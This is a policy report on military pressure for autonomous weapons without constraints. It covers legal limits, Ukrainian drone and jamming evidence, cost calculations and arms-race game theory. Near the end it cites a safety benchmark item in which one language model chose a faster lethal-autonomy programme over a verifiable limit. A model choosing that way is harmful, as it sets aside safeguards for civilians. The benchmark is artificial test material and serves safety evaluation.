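# Military and government pressure to build unconstrained autonomous devices, and whether regulation can contain their spread

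## What makes an autonomous device "unconstrained"

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons existed before artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because it explodes when somebody steps on it, without anyone choosing the victim. So does the automatic gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, gives the fullest account of how armed forces use such weapons today. Apart from mines, the uses it describes are fairly narrow. Most of these weapons fire at missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and an operator nearly always watches and can step in.

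Armed forces are increasingly using AI in targeting, developing swarms, and buying loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until a target appears and then crash into it. They have reasons to want devices without the limits that a designer, supplier or treaty would impose, and critics fear that such devices will spread beyond anyone's power to regulate them.

In this report, a constraint is any limit on what a device may do, and an unconstrained device is one from which someone has removed at least one such limit, even if all the others remain. The term is imprecise because it covers devices as different as a drone with no time limit and a drone with no human operator. These raise different problems, and a rule that covers one may miss the other.

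### Where autonomy begins

Most military drones are remotely piloted, meaning a person flies the aircraft, finds the target and releases the weapon. *Robot Ethics*, a 2007 editorial in *Science* by the novelist Robert Sawyer, describes a typical case. On 1 September 2007, the operators of an American drone spotted two people who seemed to be planting explosives near Qayyarah, Iraq, and chose to bomb them.

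In terminal guidance, an operator picks a tank on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch without a radio link, which means jamming (radio interference that cuts the link) no longer protects the tank. A person still chose the target, so the ICRC excludes weapons that merely lock on to a pre-defined target from its definition, and the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes them as semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, similarly treats a weapon as autonomous if sensor processing, rather than human input, selects the target.

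Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator may choose a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as "tanks of this model", is too broad to count as a choice. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a human still selected them.

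Software that only recommends targets is a separate category, usually called decision support. It may sort sensor data and rank possible strikes, but a person decides, so the ICRC leaves it out too. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects to any definition that covers only the drone itself. It argues that once command software assigns targets and directs drones to strike them with no operator in between, the software has selected and engaged targets in the sense of the Pentagon's definition. That seems right. The same program can go from decision support to being part of an autonomous weapon system if somebody removes the approval step.

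Nobody outside the armies that field them knows how many weapons already meet the definition. Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved. A CSIS paper states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

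### Four kinds of constraint

Design limits are built into a device's hardware and code. They include geographic bounds, a set shutdown time, a list of permitted target types, and an abort function. The Israeli Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, has a limit on target type. Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous because it finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself, but a bus with no radar cannot trigger an attack. Anyone who can rewrite the software or replace the sensor can remove such a limit.

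A supplier can also restrict what its customers do with a product, by contract or by technical means. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Such restrictions hold only while the customer needs that supplier. A maker's description of its product is an even weaker constraint. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

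Military policy, meaning what an armed force tells its own people to do, can limit how autonomously a device operates. The American firm Anduril builds the Altius drone, which can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each target. Just Security attributes this to both system design and standard operating procedure, which together make a potentially autonomous weapon run as a semi-autonomous one. Where the operator's role depends on procedure, an order is enough to change it.

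Legal limits take the longest to make and are, formally, the hardest to remove. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines forbids its parties to use, stockpile, produce or transfer mines that a person's presence sets off. If the ICRC is right to class mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, the convention already bans one kind of autonomous weapon outright, though only for the states that joined it.

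These limits overlap in practice. An abort button may exist because an engineer thought it prudent, a contract required it, a general wanted it, or a lawyer would not sign without it. If one of those reasons no longer applied, the button may well stay because of the others.

### Free of whom?

People worried that military money would produce machines without safeguards before such machines existed. In his 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

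Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, did not expect engineers to adopt the laws. He argued that there would probably never be a general law against harming people, because the military funded so much AI and robotics research and was paying for ways to harm people on "the other side". His *Science* editorial sixteen years later was milder. South Korea had established a charter of robot ethics, Japan had issued policies and a European research network was planning guidelines, but the United States had done nothing similar. Sawyer suggested only that the military purpose of many American robots "may be the reason". He also doubted that coded rules would work even if somebody wanted them, since most of Asimov's plots are about the laws going wrong.

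Sawyer's doubt has held up on killing, but obedience is different. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, published by Brookings, observed that military funders want robots that can kill and that "won't take orders from just any human". An army wants its robots to obey its own officers but not the enemy.

A device can be unconstrained in two senses. It can be free of external limits, such as those set by its manufacturer, its software supplier, foreign governments or a treaty. It can also be free of its own commander's control, so that the people who launched it cannot direct it or call it back. Armed forces often seek the first kind of freedom but rarely want the second.

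Wanting fewer outside limits on military drones is compatible with wanting to control them, as the CSIS paper shows. It recommends that the US military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to insulate it from company executives' decisions and from allied governments that might refuse a vendor's product. To support this, it cites a June 2026 presidential memorandum that requires controllability, meaning the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and correct them.

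Official language can blur the difference. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that revised American targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and accepts that future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision. These statements can both be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. But a commander who monitors a system's actions has less control than one who initiates them, even if no outsider is involved.

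Commanders do occasionally give up some control, usually to get something else they want. For example, a drone that has to work through heavy jamming may for part of its flight be unable to receive an order to stop, even though its commander did not ask for a weapon beyond his control.

### The legal minimum

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as the states party to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed in 2019. Three rules in the law of war matter most here.

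Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack put these two rules into practice by requiring attackers to check the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians where feasible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

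These duties fall on people, not machines, but when a machine selects the target, its user does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. Nobody can do that for a large area and a long flight, so the judgement is possible only with limits on place, time and target type. By the same reasoning, using a weapon whose effects its user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, which the law already forbids.

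The ICRC holds that an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated, but acknowledges that views differ. It also wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These proposals are supported by legal arguments, but existing treaties do not spell them out.

A state should review a weapon's legality before any of these rules applies on a battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of autonomous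 and semi-autonomous weapons.

Urgency can also limit the time for legal review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. Ten days may be plenty for a simple interceptor, but it looks short for a weapon that relies on machine learning. The ICRC warns that such a weapon's behaviour can change after the attack has begun, in which case it would differ slightly from what the lawyers approved.

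### One drone, one mission

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles behind a front line. Its lawyers approve the weapon for open country without civilians. The supplier's contract requires an operator to confirm each target.

The army finds the confirmation step too slow and has the supplier's restriction lifted. The airframe is unchanged, but the drone is now an autonomous weapon system. The supplier no longer limits its use, and its commander controls it as much as he chooses to. He draws a box ten kilometres square on the map, sets a time limit of forty minutes and selects a target profile for armoured vehicles. Intelligence reports indicate that the villagers have left, so he judges that any strike inside the box will be lawful and launches the drone.

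If a drone has no geographic limit, its operator loses the basis for judging whether its target profile is defensible. The drone may cross into the next valley, where nobody has checked for villagers, and a profile that was defensible in the original area could put them at risk.

Jamming can cut a drone's radio link in mid-flight. If the army requires a drone without a link to return or shut down, an enemy can end the mission with a transmitter. If the army drops that requirement, the drone continues within the area, time and target the commander chose before launch, but the commander can no longer change them or call off the mission.

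The drone then passes a line of farm lorries, which do not match the profile, and carries on searching. If the army had widened the profile to include the utility trucks that enemy soldiers use, the drone might have struck lorries full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC describes this danger in nearly those terms. A requisitioned civilian truck is a lawful target only while it serves the enemy, and its shape on a sensor does not show when that service ended. Widening the profile to include people would be worse, because a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender can look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

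Half an hour after the commander judged the attack proportionate, the drone finds a tank, and an ambulance has just pulled up beside it. An operator with a working video link and an abort function could see the ambulance and call off the strike, as the duty of precaution requires. If either the link or the abort function is missing, the attack goes ahead on the commander's earlier judgement, which assumed the tank was alone.

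If the drone finds no tank, the time limit disarms it at minute forty. Without that limit, it flies until the battery fails and comes down in a field still armed, where it is effectively a landmine.

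## Battlefield reasons for removing human control

In Ukraine, both armies now let software fly the last stretch of some drone attacks, for four main reasons: jamming cuts pilots off from their drones, missed attacks cost money, trained pilots are scarce, and some incoming weapons move faster than people can react. Each is a good reason to automate something, but the first three mostly don't justify letting software choose the target.

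### What jamming does to an attack

Most small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots watch the drone's camera feed through goggles. The pilot needs two radio links, one to receive video and one to send steering commands.

Suppose a surveillance drone spots a parked air-defence vehicle. A pilot launches an FPV drone and flies it towards the vehicle, which at common distances takes more than twenty minutes. Next to the vehicle, a portable jammer broadcasts noise on the drone's frequencies. Such Russian jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. When the drone comes within range, its video breaks up and the pilot's commands stop arriving in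 the few seconds when steering matters most, so it crashes or drifts past the target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian units frequently jam their own side's drones.

Terminal guidance lets the pilot finish steering before the drone comes within a jammer's range. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed and approves the attack, and software then steers the drone by the camera image. A jammer that reaches 300 metres is therefore little use against a drone that locked on from a kilometre away. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a terminal guidance module called Underdog. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which C.J. Chivers spent 18 months visiting front-line units and manufacturers, early versions could take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 the distance was 2,000 metres.

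Some systems can also hold a steady course through a jammed area until the link comes back. The software only keeps the drone flying, and the pilot still picks the target on the far side.

The pilot's choice of target at lock-on may be the last human decision in an attack. Chivers describes a strike on warehouses occupied by a Russian drone team at Borysivka, near the Russian border. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous drone from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The pilot and his navigator compared the video with a digital map, agreed on a building, and locked the drone onto it. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers.

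If a civilian had walked out of that building during the dive, the crew could not have called off the attack. When a piloted drone loses its link, it usually hits nothing, or at least nothing anyone chose, but a guided drone still hits whatever the pilot chose several seconds earlier. If the link survives, the pilot can still step in. At a NORDA test, the pilot repeatedly took back control just before the drone reached a moving car.

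### Hit rates, and who supplied them

Bondar's study estimates from interviews that drones succeed around 10 to 20 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. Some of the people she interviewed make the equipment. The study also reports a different baseline from front-line operators, who told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent.

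Other figures for piloted drones fall in or near the upper range. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent. Small Wars Journal (2026), also drawing on Ukrainian sources, put the effectiveness of FPV quadcopters at 20 to 50 per cent, but warned that the data are fragmentary and vary a lot between units.

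The evidence for guided drones is thinner. Schmidt's venture claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, a figure The New York Times found in a sales pamphlet. The trade site DroneXL (2026) then listed it among the key facts of the Times investigation and presented it as the hit rate of drones already deployed. The figure also appears in Bondar's study, but the study and the trade press are not two independent sources for it.

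A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle, limited, and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI guidance could still greatly improve results on average, because it probably helps most when the pilot has ordinary skills and jamming is heavy. It may not help an expert at all when there is no jamming.

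The definition of success also matters. Bondar's drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss its weak point. None of these sources describes a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software, so even if the software clearly helps, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Hit rates also go out of date quickly because the other side adapts. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (June 2026) reports that the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, surprised Russian air defences in late 2024, but its success rate then fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery.

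### What a miss costs

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, and one attempt does not affect the next, the average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate. The table also shows the flying time per hit if one pilot flies the drones one after another and each flight takes twenty minutes.

| Hit rate | Drones per hit | Flying time per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 200 minutes |
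| 15% | 6.7 | 133 minutes |
| 30% | 3.3 | 67 minutes |
| 50% | 2 | 40 minutes |
| 75% | 1.3 | 27 minutes |

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, which is consistent with the hit rates she gives. But these are averages, and a commander who needs to destroy a particular tank will want better odds. A 90 per cent chance of at least one hit requires 15 drones at a 15 per cent hit rate, but two at 75 per cent.

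A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, a $350 drone costs about $2,330 per hit. With a $100 module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, it costs $600 per hit.

The ordinary drone costs $700 per hit for a skilled pilot who already hits half the time, so the module saves at most $100 per hit. The module adds 29 per cent to the price of the drone, so to pay for itself it has to raise the hit rate by the same proportion, from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent. If the Khartia technicians are right about accuracy, it may not do that for the best pilots on a quiet day.

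Removing human control would help less in long-range attacks. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports an analysis by RUSI, a London defence think tank, of Ukrainian strikes on well-protected targets in Russia. Out of 100 to 150 drones costing $20,000 to $80,000 each, around ten arrive. That is $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that arrives, and its small warhead often does negligible damage. Some of these drones already navigate without a satellite signal by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Most fail to arrive for other reasons, such as Russian air defence, and letting them choose their own targets would not fix that.

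### Too few pilots

Hitting one target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to the 2026 CSIS paper on defining autonomy. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, so Ukraine's armed forces want to take people out of direct combat wherever they can.

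Replacing soldiers with robots does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed, however. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated all of those machines remotely. The attack kept infantry out of danger but needed many operators.

Software makes training much faster. Bondar found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. Software can also let one person manage several drones. Most FPV pilots fly one at a time, so when Russian soldiers infiltrate in large numbers, many escape between flights. Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian company, built Pasika to deal with this. It lets one pilot launch dozens of drones, send them across country and keep them hovering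 near the front. In the training exercise that The New York Times watched, pilots practised taking over the waiting drones and flying them to their targets by hand.

Pasika shows that most of the labour is in flying and waiting. Choosing the target may take a few seconds of a twenty-minute flight. An army short of pilots therefore gains most by automating the flight, and it would lose fairly little under a rule that a person must choose each target. It would lose more if dozens of drones had to strike in the same minute, but the pilots who trained on Pasika planned to leave short gaps between strikes.

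### Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot

Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence against the argument, often made by people who favour autonomous weapons, that jamming leaves armies no choice but to remove human control. These drones unwind a cable thinner than fishing line as they fly, and the cable carries video and commands as light. Radio jammers can't interfere with these signals, so the pilot can watch, steer and abort until the moment of impact.

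Russia first used fiber-optic drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. According to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, the drones helped make the Ukrainian position untenable. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia there, an unusual ratio for this war, and withdrew in March 2025.

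Ukraine then copied the idea. GSMinfo's *Дрони на оптоволокні*, a Ukrainian guide to the technology, states that the army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its state procurement agency in 2025, and almost as many again by April 2026. DroneXL counts about 80,000 AI-enhanced weapons, combining Underdog modules and systems from the company X-Drone. That count surely misses some makers, but Ukraine seems to have responded to jamming mainly with fibre-optic drones.

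The cable has drawbacks. A spool of about 15 kilometres weighs 1.4 kilograms, so the drone can carry less battery and explosive. The cable can snag on branches and buildings, and if it breaks, the pilot loses the drone. SlashGear's *How Ukrainian & Russian Militaries Combat Jam-Resistant Fiber Optic Drones, Explained* adds that these drones tend to be slower and that sunlight glinting off the cable can give away the operator's position.

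Estimates of drone range vary. In Aktuálně.cz's *Ukrajina nasazuje nové drony. Mají ničit ruské obrněnce mimo dosah rádiového spojení*, a Ukrainian drone maker puts it at about 20 kilometres with a cable and 30 by radio. The Atlantic Council gives over 30 for cable and about 40 for one new model. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing spool length with distance flown, since bends in the route use up cable.

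Price became a serious problem in 2026. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that fibre rose from around $4 a kilometre in spring to nearly $30, because drone makers compete for it with the builders of AI data centres. For a 30-kilometre drone, that is an increase from about $120 to $900. Add a $350 drone, and even a fibre-optic model that never missed would cost $1,250 per hit, about twice the $600 calculated above for terminal guidance. At the spring price, the two would have cost the same if the fibre-optic drone hit 78 per cent of the time. Fibre still beats an unguided radio drone under heavy jamming, provided that it hits more than 54 per cent of the time. (The comparison is rough, and it flatters the radio drones if a $350 model cannot fly 30 kilometres.)

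The case for terminal guidance over fibre is now mostly financial, and it could weaken again if fibre gets cheaper. According to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, some Ukrainian makers have moved to wireless control and Starlink satellite terminals at about $300 each. Both also keep a human operator in control.

Better radio equipment can also resist jamming without giving software more decisions. Russian glide bombs used to land in fields when Ukraine jammed their satellite navigation. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* attributes their recent improvement largely to antennas that separate real satellite signals from noise.

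### What the two sides' systems do

Many of the newer Ukrainian drones can recognise targets as well as chase them. The Bumblebee's software draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles in the video, and pilots told The New York Times that it often detects them before the pilots do. A person still decides which target to attack, but the software influences that choice by highlighting some targets.

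X-Drone's founder described something closer to full autonomy. He told the newspaper that his company had trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, identify it, and hit it without a pilot. His description doesn't specify whether planners assign it one particular tank or any tank in a given area, which determines whether it is an autonomous weapon system.

The Hornet, a longer-range drone from Schmidt's company, hits Russian lorries on the road to Crimea. Glavcom's *Ексголова Google розкрив головну зброю майбутніх війн* states that it locks on at 300 to 500 metres and can dive without a link to its operator. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* reports that Russian analysts who took apart wrecked Hornets found much the same, and adds that the drone strikes up to 160 kilometres behind the front. Glavcom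 gives its price as $10,000 to $11,000, while Aktuálně.cz gives €5,000. Neither article makes clear whether the operator or the drone chooses the target.

Russian examinations of Ukrainian weapons are some of the better evidence available, since Russian engineers have no reason to advertise them. In spring 2025, a Russian drone manufacturer took apart a Ukrainian Bumblebee drone and concluded that it could operate in total radio silence. A second Russian report said that no effective countermeasure existed, but its author organises combat-drone exhibitions and may have wanted to alarm his readers.

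Less is known about Russia's systems. Conflict Armament Research, a private group that traces weapons, examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia is also adopting AI-enhanced weapons. In December 2025 The New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, which is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian account of the V2U.

These weapons are also a small part of the war. Ukraine was making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and the 80,000 AI-enhanced weapons that DroneXL counted come to less than 2 per cent of that. Their effect may be larger than their share. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz lists greater autonomy against jamming, longer-range drones and success in the Black Sea among the reasons Ukraine has recently done better.

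Distance is a better argument than jamming for letting a drone search on its own, because a control cable can get around jamming but can't reach 200 kilometres behind the front. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide a drone to the target area and leave it to search there if the link fails. He warns that over such a distance an error could turn the drone against friendly troops or civilians. Operators can sometimes keep a link over long distances. In summer 2025, a Ukrainian team controlled a Bumblebee drone over the internet and hit a Russian van roughly 300 miles away.

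Ukraine intends to build drones that would find and destroy targets without human involvement. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said his ministry was working on them with Palantir, SpaceX and Schmidt's company. The drones that journalists and Russian engineers have examined so far are less autonomous.

### Speed

Pilots have trouble with moving targets because the video reaches them late. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Terminal guidance solves this because the software on board works from the live picture. But the pilot has already chosen the lorry, so the delay is a reason to automate only the steering.

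Defending against incoming weapons is harder on people. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, or about 190 a day, according to a Texty.org.ua analysis reported by Censor.NET in *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*. About 1,500 of the drones launched in July had jet engines, up from 350 in June.

Ukraine's network of acoustic sensors illustrates how much time a defender has to respond. According to CSIS, one station can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away and a cruise missile up to 6.9, and the alert typically appears on the military's shared map within 12 seconds. A jet-powered drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 4.8 kilometres in 58 seconds, leaving 46 seconds after the alert. A cruise missile at 250 metres a second leaves about 16. If a person needs ten seconds to check and approve each target, one operator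 can deal with four drones or a single missile. A chain of sensors gives more warning, and more operators can share the work, but a large enough salvo will still overwhelm them.

Usually a person approves the defence in advance for a certain area of sky and a certain kind of target, as with the automatic guns on warships. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, but the objections to autonomy are weaker here than anywhere else, because the targets are objects, they are usually easy to tell from civilian ones, and doing nothing is likely to get people killed.

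The acoustic network has a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. If that means 1.6 in every hundred alerts, and each drone causes one alert, a defence that fired at every alert would fire at something harmless about three times a day. Ukraine instead uses the alerts to decide when to switch on its radars.

Slow human reactions are less clearly the reason drones currently get through. Zambian Observer's *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Admit Struggling to Catch Russia’s New High-Speed Jet Drones* quotes the commander of a Ukrainian interceptor squadron, who attributes success to luck, the pilot's skill, and catching the drone when it slows to turn. His pilots need an interceptor at least 25 per cent faster than its target, and most of theirs run out of battery before they catch it, a problem targeting software would not solve. Ukraine's General Staff says crewed fighter aircraft play a key role against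 the jet-powered drones, and claims in UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* that the defenders bring down nearly 60 per cent of them on average.

The biggest raids do not always overwhelm the defence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that in some attacks, particularly large ones and those deep into the country, only 5 per cent of the drones hit anything. On days with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50 per cent did. The targets probably differed, so this does not prove that larger raids are easier to stop, but if human defenders were simply running out of time, one would expect a higher share of drones to hit in larger raids.

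Training is a more obvious bottleneck. Donald Hill writes in *Україна вибудовує нову оборону від дронів* that an interceptor pilot needs up to six months to become effective, and that 170 of Ukraine's roughly 300 crews shot down no drones in 2025. Many of those crews were new and lacked the training and equipment they needed. Software that flies the final chase could help them a good deal, with a person still choosing which drone to chase. Ukraine has begun to use it, but AI-driven systems had destroyed only dozens of Russian drones, according to Low (2026) in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, a digest of a New York Times report from June. Ukrainian interceptors of all kinds destroyed more than 3,500 in May alone.

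In the trenches, speed is a much stronger argument for removing human control. An FPV drone can fly at 70 miles an hour, so soldiers who notice it 300 metres away have less than ten seconds to react. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it eventually wants to place sentry drones in front of a trench, where they would detect approaching drones, launch themselves and ram them. No person could approve each launch in time. The sentries would have to tell enemy drones from friendly ones, which is difficult when both armies fly similar quadcopters, but most mistakes would mean losing only a cheap Ukrainian drone.

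This argument applies to the incoming weapon, but not to the people who launched it. They are usually kilometres away and often still there some time later. At Borysivka, two Ukrainian attacks on an enemy drone team failed, and the pilot and his navigator still had time to check the map and try again.

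## Rivalry between states, and the reasons armed forces keep limits

Armies that are not at war also develop autonomous weapons, partly because they fear that a rival will field them first. But weapons without limits may shoot down their own side's aircraft, behave unpredictably, escalate a crisis, or become impossible for commanders to stop. An army therefore has selfish reasons to keep some limits even if its rival keeps none.

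### The security dilemma

Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*. The classic analysis, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), uses the British navy as one example. Britain needed its navy to keep shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever Britain intended.

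Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but it would still be better off than if only Russia had built. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither side would build. Someone could make much the same case today for drones that choose their own targets.

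In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other side does, yet both are worse off if both arm than if neither does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, includes a version about lethal autonomous weapons, in which a defence minister must choose between a verifiable limit and a faster programme. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the faster programme, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

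Jervis contrasts this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual restraint is everybody's first choice and people defect only because they fear others will. Which game fits depends on whether a state would want the weapon even if its rival gave it up. Ukraine probably would, because automation would still help with its shortage of soldiers and pilots even if Russia promised restraint.

If a Prisoner's Dilemma happens only once, defecting is the only rational choice, but cooperation becomes possible if the same players meet repeatedly. According to Jervis, the strongest motive for defecting is fear of the damage a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive that damage can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed about whether their country was in this position when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme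 thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Falling behind in drones looks less dangerous than falling behind in hydrogen bombs. Russia's head start with fibre-optic drones helped it retake the territory Ukraine held in Kursk, but Ukraine survived and copied the drones. A small country that an enemy could overrun in a few days would have less time to catch up.

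Competition in military AI may not be an arms race in the strict sense. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that can be counted, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than in real arms races. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports his view but predicts that current wars will intensify competition anyway. It describes the resulting increase in the risk of a great-power war as plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest.

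### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make everybody less careful. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

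A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

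*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than *D*/*e*, capped at 1. If it is any safer, the follower takes the risk and wins. The paper gives the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Lead (*D*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

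A leader with a lead of 0.1 cannot raise its safety level above 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by letting it win, but about 0.4 by overtaking it with a safety level just under 0.4. If the leader chose 0.2, the follower would get 0.1 either way and gain nothing by overtaking. The leader could also be safer if the two sides disliked each other less, since halving *e* has the same effect as doubling the lead.

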